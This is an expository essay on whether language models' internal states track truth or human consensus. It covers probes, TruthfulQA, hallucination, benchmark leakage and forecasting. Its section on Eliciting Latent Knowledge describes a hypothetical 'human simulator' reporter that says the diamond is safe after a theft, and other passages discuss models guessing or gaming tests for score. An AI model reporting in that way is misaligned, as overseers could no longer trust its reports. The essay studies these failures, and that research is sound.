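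Evidence from large models is more encouraging, though indirect. When Meta's Llama-3-8B completed a sentence about which language someone speaks, it gave the correct word about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B at several points in its training. Its recall of facts rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 88% at step 143,000, and a probe became better at detecting whether the preceding sentences were true, but the two phases overlapped much more than in the toy world. The researchers found no sign that rescaling creates the truth direction in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as only one of several possibilities.

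In these experiments, "true" refers to the attribute that occurs most often with a given subject in the training data. If 99% of the examples had paired the Great Wall with "visible from the Moon", the network would have learned to treat "visible" as the true answer, and a museum page that correctly denied it would have looked like the start of a false example. The loss would have fallen by the same amount. Recognising falsehood also doesn't make the network avoid it, because recognising a false passage lowers the loss by helping the network predict the falsehoods that follow.

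### Reliable and unreliable writers

An older explanation relies on who wrote the text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, treat the training data as the work of many "agents", such as the BBC or a conspiracy website, each with its own beliefs and style. No agent is right about everything, but reliable agents resemble one another in how formally they write or which facts they accept. Joshi and colleagues call such a cluster a *persona*. If a network can tell from the text so far that a reliable kind of writer produced it, it can predict what that kind of writer would say about a new topic. They define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in the field accept, so text that blamed stomach acid for ulcers would have counted as truthful in 1982.

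They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early chatbot, with questions that many people get wrong. A probe read Alpaca's activations as it processed each question, before it had written any answer, and predicted whether the answer would be truthful. The probe scored about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, which is modestly better than guessing. Since there was no answer yet, the probe must have picked up something about the question, and the researchers suggest it was the question's style or a false assumption in it.

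They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The proportion of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. When they trained it on false answers instead, the proportion fell to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it at all. A model can't work out facts about the weather from the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality, so the training had probably switched Alpaca from one general way of answering to another. But the correct answer to many of these questions is "no", so the training could have simply taught Alpaca to answer "no". On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, the proportion rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

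A third experiment used invented arithmetic. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 under the true meaning (addition) and 1 under the false one (subtraction). A label showed which agent had written each equation. When some agents were consistently reliable and others consistently unreliable, a small network trained on the equations extended an agent's habits to an operator that had not appeared with that agent in training. When every agent was reliable about some operators and not about others, the network did this only erratically, and it treated the most truthful of the new agents as untruthful.

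Probes found both the true and the false answer in the network's activations just before it wrote one, whichever agent it was imitating. It had apparently computed both and then output the one that agent would give. If this happens in large models too, a network may represent the right answer without believing it, since it represents the wrong answer in much the same way.

Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features mark the truthful persona, and that these could be superficial, such as formality. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world has no stylistic differences, so it shows that a network can learn to tell true statements from false ones without them, but not that real models do.

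### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

In all these experiments, something earlier in the text indicates whether the next statement is likely to be true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asks which answer a network prefers when there is no such clue. The paper is a single-author preprint, and almost all its experiments use mathematical text. Krestnikov wrote 5,000 problems in algebra, arithmetic and calculus and put each into the training data twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, the errors were random, so a solution simplifying 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x might end with 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem came from one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which would always give 2x + 5 here.

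A network that simply matches frequencies should give half of its probability to the correct solution. Krestnikov therefore measured:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced for that problem.

Earlier work on contradictory data mostly measured how often a network gives the correct answer more probability than one particular wrong answer. This pairwise measure exaggerates the preference for truth. Random errors could take about 12 forms per problem on average. A network that has learned that half the solutions are wrong, but not in what way, will give 0.5 to the correct answer and about 0.04 to each of 12 wrong ones. The correct answer then comes out ahead in every pairwise comparison, even though the network gives it no more probability than the wrong answers combined.

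| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Pairwise accuracy, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these networks assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, nine points more than its frequency. The pairwise measure would have suggested an advantage of 37 points. On a second mathematical corpus, the share was 59.4% at the same network size. Small networks put some of their probability on answers that never occurred in training, so their low shares for the correct solution don't show that they gave errors more probability than correct solutions. One with 3.5 million parameters put probability on such answers even when Krestnikov trained it on correct solutions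 alone.

When one false rule produced the errors, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. The figures are slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Pairwise accuracy still matters to users, who usually see only an answer that the network gives a high probability. When errors are scattered, the correct answer can be the most probable one even if the network gives it a probability no higher than its frequency in the training data. Krestnikov had the largest networks write out their most probable solutions. Those trained with random errors got 52.8% of test problems right, against 35.5% for those trained with errors that followed a consistent rule. So a model can give mostly true answers without any preference for truth, because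 there is only one right answer and the errors are divided among many wrong ones.

Krestnikov began with a theory about why the correct side might have an advantage. A correct method is compact, because a network can store it once and apply it to every problem, whereas random errors have to be memorised one at a time. A single false rule is just as compact as the true one, so it should do equally well. The theory fits the main contrast, but two experiments designed to confirm it didn't. They now serve as negative controls:

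- **Several false rules.** Krestnikov used between one and ten compact false rules and chose one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, and the first version of the paper treated this as its central evidence. But the correct share stayed at about 48%, and it fell to 39% with ten rules. The jump came entirely from splitting the wrong answers.
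- **Longer and longer false rules.** The false answer to a × b was a × b plus a number from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If compactness mattered, the correct side should do better as the table grows. At 86 million parameters, its share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%.

The one-entry table is also a single consistent false rule, but the correct side had a small advantage over it at every size. A consistent error therefore doesn't always do as well as the truth. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

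A further experiment suggests that it matters more whether a network can predict *which* error will appear. The networks had between 418 million and about 3 billion parameters, and Krestnikov always compared the correct answer with the same set of about 17 wrong ones. When the training program chose a wrong answer at random, the correct answer got around 55% of the probability. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the wrong answer, the network could learn the pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to around 44%. The correct answer still got about 65% when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the pattern picked out, so the drop doesn't show that the network had come to prefer the false system. The networks may just have become less sure of the correct answer, but Krestnikov can't check this because he kept only the ratios and deleted the networks.

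Frequency mattered more than any of this. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, a small network gave the false answer more probability than the true one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise measure is fair here because there is only one false answer, so probability can't be split among several. Krestnikov got a similar result for consistent errors with Wikipedia paragraphs, by replacing names systematically so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". When half of the training paragraphs had these replacements, the networks showed no preference for the originals.

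The networks are tiny by current standards, and swapping France for Japan is not a realistic error. Still, the difference between scattered and consistent errors applies to the examples of the Wall and the ulcers. People who misremember the year of a battle give different wrong years, so the correct year may well be the most common answer. But people who are wrong about the Great Wall all say that it is visible, and the magazines of 1982 all blamed ulcers on stress. Nothing in Krestnikov's results suggests that pretraining would filter out errors like these.

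### False answers from true text

A pretrained model would produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and none in the right season.

Their explanation compares writing a correct statement with recognising one. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of randomly chosen false ones. We can make any language model take this test by counting a statement as true if the model's probability for it is above a certain threshold. Let V be the set of acceptable answers to a question and E the set of plausible wrong answers. Then, when all the questions have equally many of each, the paper proves that:

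error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which is small for a well-trained base model. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If a model has no idea when someone was born, it can do no better than chance on the test, an error rate of 1/2. The formula then implies that nearly all the birthdays it writes for such people will be wrong.

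The paper also estimates how often this will happen, using an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings this year were of species she saw only once. Then about a fifth of her next sightings will probably be of species she hasn't seen yet. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, we should expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often in the training data.

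A system that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums, and said "I don't know" to everything else would be easy to build and would never make this kind of mistake. But it would predict ordinary text very badly, because people who write about someone's birthday usually give a date. The mistakes result from matching the text well. The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse because they also copy errors from their training data. The myth about the Wall is one of these copied errors, and post-training reduces some of them.

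Guessing is harder to get rid of, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a 1% chance of being right therefore gets a higher expected score if it guesses. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Like Owens's contestant, the model has good reason to guess without having good reason to believe its guess.

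They propose that tests should state how confident a model has to be before it answers. For a threshold t, a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is only 80% sure should say that it doesn't know. A model that did well on such tests would need some internal estimate of whether its answer was right, which is closer to what believers need than skill at guessing. But "right" would still mean matching the answer key, and an answer key from 1982 would have given the point for naming stomach acid as the cause of ulcers.

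## Telling truth apart from human agreement

A model that followed the truth and a model that followed well-informed people would give the same answers to most questions. Tests can't easily distinguish the two, because test writers take their answer keys from specialists and reference books and copy any errors in them. If the specialists were wrong about 20 questions on a 1,000-question test, a model that always agreed with them would get full marks, while one that was always right would score 98%.

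To tell whether a model's answers follow truth or human agreement, researchers need questions on which the two differ, and a better source for the answers than agreement. The public is sometimes wrong where experts are right, as with the belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Experts are sometimes wrong too, as when doctors thought stress caused most ulcers. On other questions there is no human answer to agree with, because nobody knew the answer when developers trained the model.

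### Popular errors

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They used the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that training rewarded because it was common in the text the model learned from. When OpenAI's GPT-3 said that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, it was probably repeating what people write. Its answer of 14,812 for the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643) was a different kind of error, because it hadn't learned to multiply.

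To build the TruthfulQA benchmark, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong, tested them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. Human judges marked the models' answers. For comparison, one person outside the project answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and about two minutes for each. An answer counted as true if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" counted as true. The judges marked separately whether an answer was informative.

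| Answers | Best model (the largest GPT-3) | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

The comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, since the researchers chose more than half of the questions partly because it had got them wrong. More surprisingly, larger models generally did worse. In another family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model only repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

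We should expect this if pretraining pushes a network's probabilities toward the frequencies in its text, since a larger network can match them more closely. But odd wording in the questions might also have confused the larger models. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary trivia question of the same form. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on these questions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. The decline with size also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which had not been used to choose the questions. Lin and colleagues admit that they could not rule out a subtler weakness related to the questions' meaning.

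TruthfulQA counts an answer as true only if it is literally true of the real world, but each answer in its key relies on a source such as a Wikipedia page. An outside checker disagreed with the key on 7% of 100 questions, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreements were the checker's mistakes. So the test can distinguish a model that repeats popular errors from one that follows the best available sources, but it can't distinguish a model that follows those sources from one that follows the truth.

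### What a high score means now

The finding about size no longer holds. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the test's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even base models seem to improve with size. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested on a new two-choice version, was probably close to human performance, though nobody had measured how people do on that version. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability. The post's explanation is that a good score takes both knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which post-training can supply.

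Nobody has established why base models improved. A larger network may be better at recognising that a page of trivia questions with correct answers comes from a careful writer. It would then repeat fewer popular errors while still only predicting text.

A model can also score well without knowing anything about misconceptions. The old multiple-choice version paired one true answer with several false ones, some of which paraphrased each other, so a model could do well by avoiding answers that resembled each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner and a co-author showed that a few simple rules of this kind could reach 79.6% without seeing the question. The two-choice version was meant to prevent this.

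Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a simple classifier six facts about the form of each answer in the two-choice version, such as its length and how much hedging and how many negations it contained. With no access to the question or to facts about the world, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Most of its success came from negation. According to the project's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A model could therefore be right about the Great Wall just because it had learned to say "no" to surprising claims.

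Namjoo and colleagues then had a language model write 131 questions on which the false answer had the telltale features and the true answer was a plain statement, and they checked the results by hand. A classifier built from the language model Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got only 27% of these right, much worse than guessing. When the researchers removed the 314 TruthfulQA pairs that most clearly gave away the answer and trained the classifier on the remaining 476, it got 45%. The features probably didn't determine how models ranked, however, because 14 openly available models ranked in nearly the same order on the shortened test as on the full one (a rank correlation of 0.915).

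This makes recent scores hard to interpret. In September 2026 the six-feature classifier would have beaten 16 of the 18 models on one public leaderboard, but the leaderboard scores models that have read the question, so its scores and the classifier's measure different things. The leaderboard is also weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026, since its top entry in May had only 8 billion parameters.

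A model may also have seen the answers in training. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and there is some evidence that parts of it have reached training data. One leak test hides part of a test question and measures how closely a model's guess matches the original. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) used this method on TruthfulQA and flagged Google's gemma-7b but not Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 0.03 against a threshold of 0.4. *PaCoST* (2024) used a different statistical method on six popular tests, including TruthfulQA, and suspected that each had leaked into the training data of at least one model.

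Leaks can be much worse than this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes what happened when base models were allowed to keep writing past the end of an answer. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, recited 85% of the questions in a science test called OpenBookQA, with their answers. Its score fell from 98.6 to 14.2 when the researchers marked those questions as wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited none of them. TruthfulQA was not one of the 20 tests in the study, so these figures can't be applied to it. But a model that had memorised TruthfulQA's answer key would be agreeing with Lin, Hilton and Evans, and its score would not show whether it could recognise a popular error that they hadn't thought of.

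### When the experts were wrong

To test whether a model can do better than the experts, we need a question they got wrong and a model that hasn't read the correction. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), asking a current model to behave as though its knowledge stopped earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned later, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

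Developers therefore have to train a model on old text alone. The vintage model of Levine and colleagues is one example, and TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), is another. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents a family of smaller models for scientific text, each trained from scratch on papers, patents and web pages from up to a given year. A researcher could in principle ask the models in such a family, year by year, about the same disputed finding.

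Published tests of these models mostly concern events, however, and very few studies examine whether a model can be right where its period's experts were wrong. The TypewriterLM test used 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff shows historical knowledge, and one about a later event suggests that modern text has leaked into the training data. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising their model found newspaper summaries of events from different decades. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, that model's responses expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. Many well-informed people in 1930 might have said something similar, but these examples are anecdotes.

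Continental drift would be a better subject for the missing experiment than ulcers, because the books of 1982 contained so little of the evidence about ulcers. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had moved, citing their matching coastlines and the same fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. His book came out in English in 1924. Most geologists, particularly in America, rejected the idea, partly because nobody could say what force would move a continent, and they accepted it only in the 1960s. A model trained on English text from before 1931 could learn from both the evidence and the rejection. If it gave drift a higher probability than geologists of the time did, and a higher one than the frequency of the claim in its text would suggest, it might be weighing the evidence for itself.

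One success wouldn't show much, though, because a model that simply favored lone challengers would also be right about Wegener. It would be wrong about Percival Lowell, an American astronomer who argued in the same period that intelligent beings had dug canals on Mars. A fair test therefore has to include challengers who were wrong. Suppose that the old text contains 100 disputes in which a minority challenged the experts, and that the minority was right in 10. A model that always agreed with the minority would get all 10 of the overturned findings right but the other 90 disputes wrong.

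It would also have to exclude leaks of later knowledge, which would do the most damage here. TypewriterLM's makers note that even a correct answer about an early event may come from a modern account that slipped into the collection. The vintage model's makers avoided using modern AI systems to turn scanned pages into text, because such systems can insert present-day facts. But they used another language model as the judge in post-training, which is another way for later knowledge to get in.

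The most ambitious proposal asks a model to do more than choose between rival experts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reported this as an open question.

### Questions nobody had answered

Forecasts avoid the problem of old text because the answer doesn't exist yet. Tournaments usually mark them with the *Brier score*, the average of

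(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In *ForecastBench* (2024), Ezra Karger and colleagues put questions about future events to people and to language models, and the expert forecasters did significantly better than the best model of the time.

A model can score well without any independent contact with the facts, because it can copy the forecasts that people trade and publish. Suppose a prediction market gives each of many events a probability of 0.7, and 70% of them happen. The market's average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and a model that copies the market gets the same. A model that could divide the events into a half with a 90% chance and a half with a 50% chance would get a better score of 0.17, but it would have to use information that the market price didn't reflect. So forecasts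 separate truth from human agreement only when a model beats the crowd often enough to rule out luck.

Ashokkumar and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, used social science experiments instead. In these experiments, researchers typically show different groups of people different messages and compare their survey answers. In an earlier version of the work from 2024, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects across 70 American experiments. The correlation was 0.90 for the unpublished experiments, whose results couldn't have been in the training data.

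That rules out recall, but it separates truth from human agreement less well than it appears to, because the fact to be predicted is what people will say after reading something. A system that had learned only how people talk, and had no view on whether any of it was right, would be well placed to predict that. An experiment in chemistry would be a better test, because how molecules behave doesn't depend on what people write about them.

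Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used the same collection of experiments for another purpose. They described two versions of an experiment to a model and asked it 16 separate questions about which version would produce the higher average. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked the model to choose a version for a follow-up study or to accept or refuse a bet. They did the same with medical cases and with a game in which players must work out who is secretly a werewolf. For each case they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was:

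logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), which maps the numbers between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, and a and b are constants for that question.

With the most capable models, the predictions ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, and with weaker ones they did much worse. So a strong model's answers about something it can't look up are consistent with one another, as if they came from a single degree of confidence. For an interpretationist, who asks only whether beliefs explain behaviour, this is good evidence of belief. But z could be a consistent estimate of what most people would expect, and Smolin and Wilder's formula would fit just as well.

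Unsolved mathematical problems make it harder for a model to succeed by matching human expectations, because those expectations rarely amount to a solution. One example is how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 until Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, had found one with 593. Anyone can check it by computing the distances between the centres.

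Even here, researchers have to check that the problem was unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had done something useful, but, as Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained, it had found published solutions he hadn't known about.

If a model solves a problem that truly was open, it didn't repeat a stored answer or follow a consensus, because neither existed. But this doesn't show that the model's states have the function of being true. A state whose function was to match how a competent mathematician would continue a proof would also often lead to a valid proof, because competent mathematicians mostly write valid ones. And if a state gets its function from its training history, a success after training can't have helped give it that function.

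A mechanism's success on new cases can still be evidence about its training history. If it gets new cases right, it probably got the training cases right in the same way, and training may well have preserved it for that reason. Its success on the new cases would then be like the pumping of a newborn animal's heart. This argument is reasonable for mathematics, where predicting the text correctly usually means giving the correct answer. It is weaker for medicine or history, where much of the text was wrong.

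People come to accept a new proof once they have checked it. Problems that call for a new proof can therefore separate truth from what people agree on now, but not from the verdict a careful human checker would reach.

### The human simulator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made that last distinction central to their Alignment Research Center report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, has learned to predict what the cameras will show after any action. To do this well, it presumably represents what is going on in the vault, including things the cameras miss. The developers want to be able to ask it, "Is the diamond still there?"

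So they train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the predictor's internal states. They collect many cases in which people are confident of the answer, and reward the reporter for giving the answer that people gave. Two quite different reporters would do well:

- The **direct translator** finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage, and says that.

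Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tapes a convincing photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor represents the theft because it has to predict what the camera will show if someone knocks the photograph down. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no", but the human simulator answers "yes" because a person who watched the footage would see a diamond.

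The training data contains no such case, because the developers included only cases in which people could tell what had happened. On those cases the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help to select one over the other. If people have mislabelled a few cases, training would favour the human simulator. With 10,000 labelled cases and 50 mistaken labels, a direct translator would disagree with the labels 50 times, while a perfect human simulator would never disagree with them.

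Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to make training favour the translator over the human simulator, such as rewarding the reporter for being simple or for using little computation. For each one, they looked for a situation in which training would still produce the simulator. If the predictor represents the world very differently from how we do, for example, translating its representation could be more complicated than simulating a person. They found no method that worked in every case they could imagine, but this doesn't mean that developers would usually get the human simulator.

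The report is about how to get true answers out of a system, so it assumes that the system represents the truth somewhere. If a chatbot's answers about ulcers came from a human simulator, they would track consensus, but some other state inside the chatbot might still have the function of being true. The rewards fit both reporters, so they don't settle which function the reporter's own states have, just as the passages about Paris didn't settle the function of the state S.

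### Whose consensus?

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied agreement between language models rather than between people. They tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own chances of success that no outsider has. They gave questions to three models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained probes to predict, from activations at the end of the question, whether a particular model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read a different model's.

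On the full set of questions, another model's activations mostly predicted a model's success as well as its own did. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe could predict Llama's success from signs of Gemma's.

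They therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They left the training data unchanged because a probe trained only on the disagreements could have learned just to reverse whatever the other model did. On factual questions, the model's own activations now had a small advantage, about 5%, in all nine comparisons, but on mathematical questions they had none. The researchers think the advantage comes from whether the model manages to retrieve a particular fact from its memory.

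None of this compares truth with human consensus, because "correct" means that the answer matched the key. But the design would suit that comparison. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary questions and test it only where popular belief and a good answer key differ. If the probe's outputs matched the key, it would at least not be detecting popular opinion. To separate expert opinion from truth, she would again need the overturned findings and the old models.

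Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied much the same idea to a model's opinion of its own answers. A model usually judges its correct answers to be correct and its wrong ones to be wrong, so a probe that seems to detect correctness may be detecting the model's approval instead. To separate the two, Lu compared wrong answers that the model endorsed with right answers that it rejected. A direction that separated right answers from wrong ones in mathematics mostly ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher when applied to questions about films, and the same was true in reverse. This happened in all four models tested, and a related direction fitted to the models' approval also carried over to the two-choice TruthfulQA. The sample included only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only judgements that it made with high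 confidence, so it can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

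## Accuracy as a test of belief: what probes inside models find

A probe can show that something in a model's activations correlates with correct answers, but a state must do more than correlate with them to resemble a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets out four conditions for such a state, and other researchers have since tested models against them.

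They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over. An economist can pay forecasters according to their Brier scores, and a forecaster who wants to earn as much as possible then does best to report the probability she really holds. A language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear that it would care. But researchers can examine every one of its activations, change any of them and run the model again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a forecaster. (Smolin and Wilder's later results suggest that hypothetical bets can reveal more about the strongest models than Herrmann and Levinstein expected.)

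### Four conditions for a belief-like state

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | What it requires | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | It marks "Penguins can fly" as true |
| Coherence | The state roughly obeys logic and probability, and doesn't depend on wording | It is confident that seven is larger than two but not that two is smaller than seven |
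| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for every subject | The method works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Changing the state makes no difference to the answers |

Coherence also applies to combinations of statements. A method that measures how strongly a model holds that Paris is in France, and that Proust was a French author, should also work on a sentence that joins the two with "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Coherence alone is a weak condition, because many properties other than truth are coherent. The statements that are true in a novel where Lyon is the capital of France are consistent with one another, and so, more or less,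 are the things most Westerners believe.

Uniformity is partly for the researchers' convenience, because if the same direction separates true statements from false ones about cities, numbers and medicines, they can use it to find out a model's view on a subject where they don't know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single state that plays the role of belief.

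The use condition is the closest to Ramsey's idea that beliefs guide action. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a chatbot whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, and the chatbot then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. Results are usually harder to interpret, because the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. When researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, they know it should go on to write "is" instead of "are". With beliefs, they also need to know the model's goal, since a deceiver needs true beliefs as much as an honest adviser does but acts on them differently.

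### Accuracy on questions the model should know

The argument for using accuracy as a test of belief is that beliefs should help explain success. If a model does well at many tasks, its true beliefs should be part of the reason. If a state were mostly wrong and this didn't make the model any worse at its tasks, the state would explain none of the model's success, and there would be little point in calling it a belief.

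Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy only on questions where we know the answer and have good grounds for expecting the model to know it too. They compare this with the *principle of charity*, which Davidson thought we need to interpret anyone. A linguist who meets a speaker of an untranslated language has to start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and assume that he is mostly right about them. Once she understands him, she can discover that he is wrong about something else. Similarly, researchers can use easy questions to find a belief-like state and then use that state to look for the model's false beliefs.

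The philosopher David Lewis proposed a version of charity that expects people to make the mistakes we would have made with their evidence. This version suits the model of 1982 better, because anyone who had read only its books would have blamed acid and stress for ulcers. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a standard of reasonableness might be more appealing philosophically, but it's very hard to say which falsehoods a reader of most of the internet ought to believe. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's own rule, researchers would leave the ulcer question out of the test for that model, since nobody could expect it to know the answer.

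The restriction excludes statements about free will, Keynesian economics or the benefits of multivitamins, because their truth isn't settled. For the settled questions that remain, truth coincides with several other properties. True statements about capital cities, for example, are also easy to check online, and scientists and most of the public accept them. A state that tracked any of these properties instead of truth would also pass the test.

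Even a state that tracked the truth itself might not have the function of being true, just as a drop of mercury changes with temperature but doesn't have the function of showing it. On a teleosemantic theory, a state whose function is to be true could be false most of the time, and would then fail the accuracy test. So accuracy is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a state to aim at truth, though it may be evidence that the state does if the best explanation of its accuracy is that training preserved it for being accurate.

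### How researchers build a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a typical procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers:

1. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, each with a label.
2. They ran the model on every statement and recorded its activations at the final full stop, which can take in information from all the earlier words. At each layer this gave a list h of 4,096 numbers, from which they subtracted the average list.
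3. They set aside 30% of the statements. On the other 1,116, a training program adjusted a list w of 4,096 weights, so that the following formula gave high values for true statements and low values for false ones:

   p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

4. They tested the result on the 478 statements they had set aside.

The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. With two activations and w = (1.5, −0.5), a statement with h = (2, 1) gets a score of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, or a probability of 0.92. A statement with h = (−1, 1) gets −2, or 0.12. The list w is the truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the probability faster than moving them any other way. Levinstein and Herrmann emphasise in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* that the probe never receives the sentence.

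Researchers usually report a probe's *AUROC*, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly but gives the false ones higher scores.

Testing on fresh statements is essential because a classifier with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 1,116 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Choosing the best of many layers can also make noise look like a result. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher's study of small models, measured this effect by randomly swapping the labels "true" and "false" within 45 pairs of statements. The best of 29 layers then had an average AUROC of 0.588, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.938 for the real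 labels.

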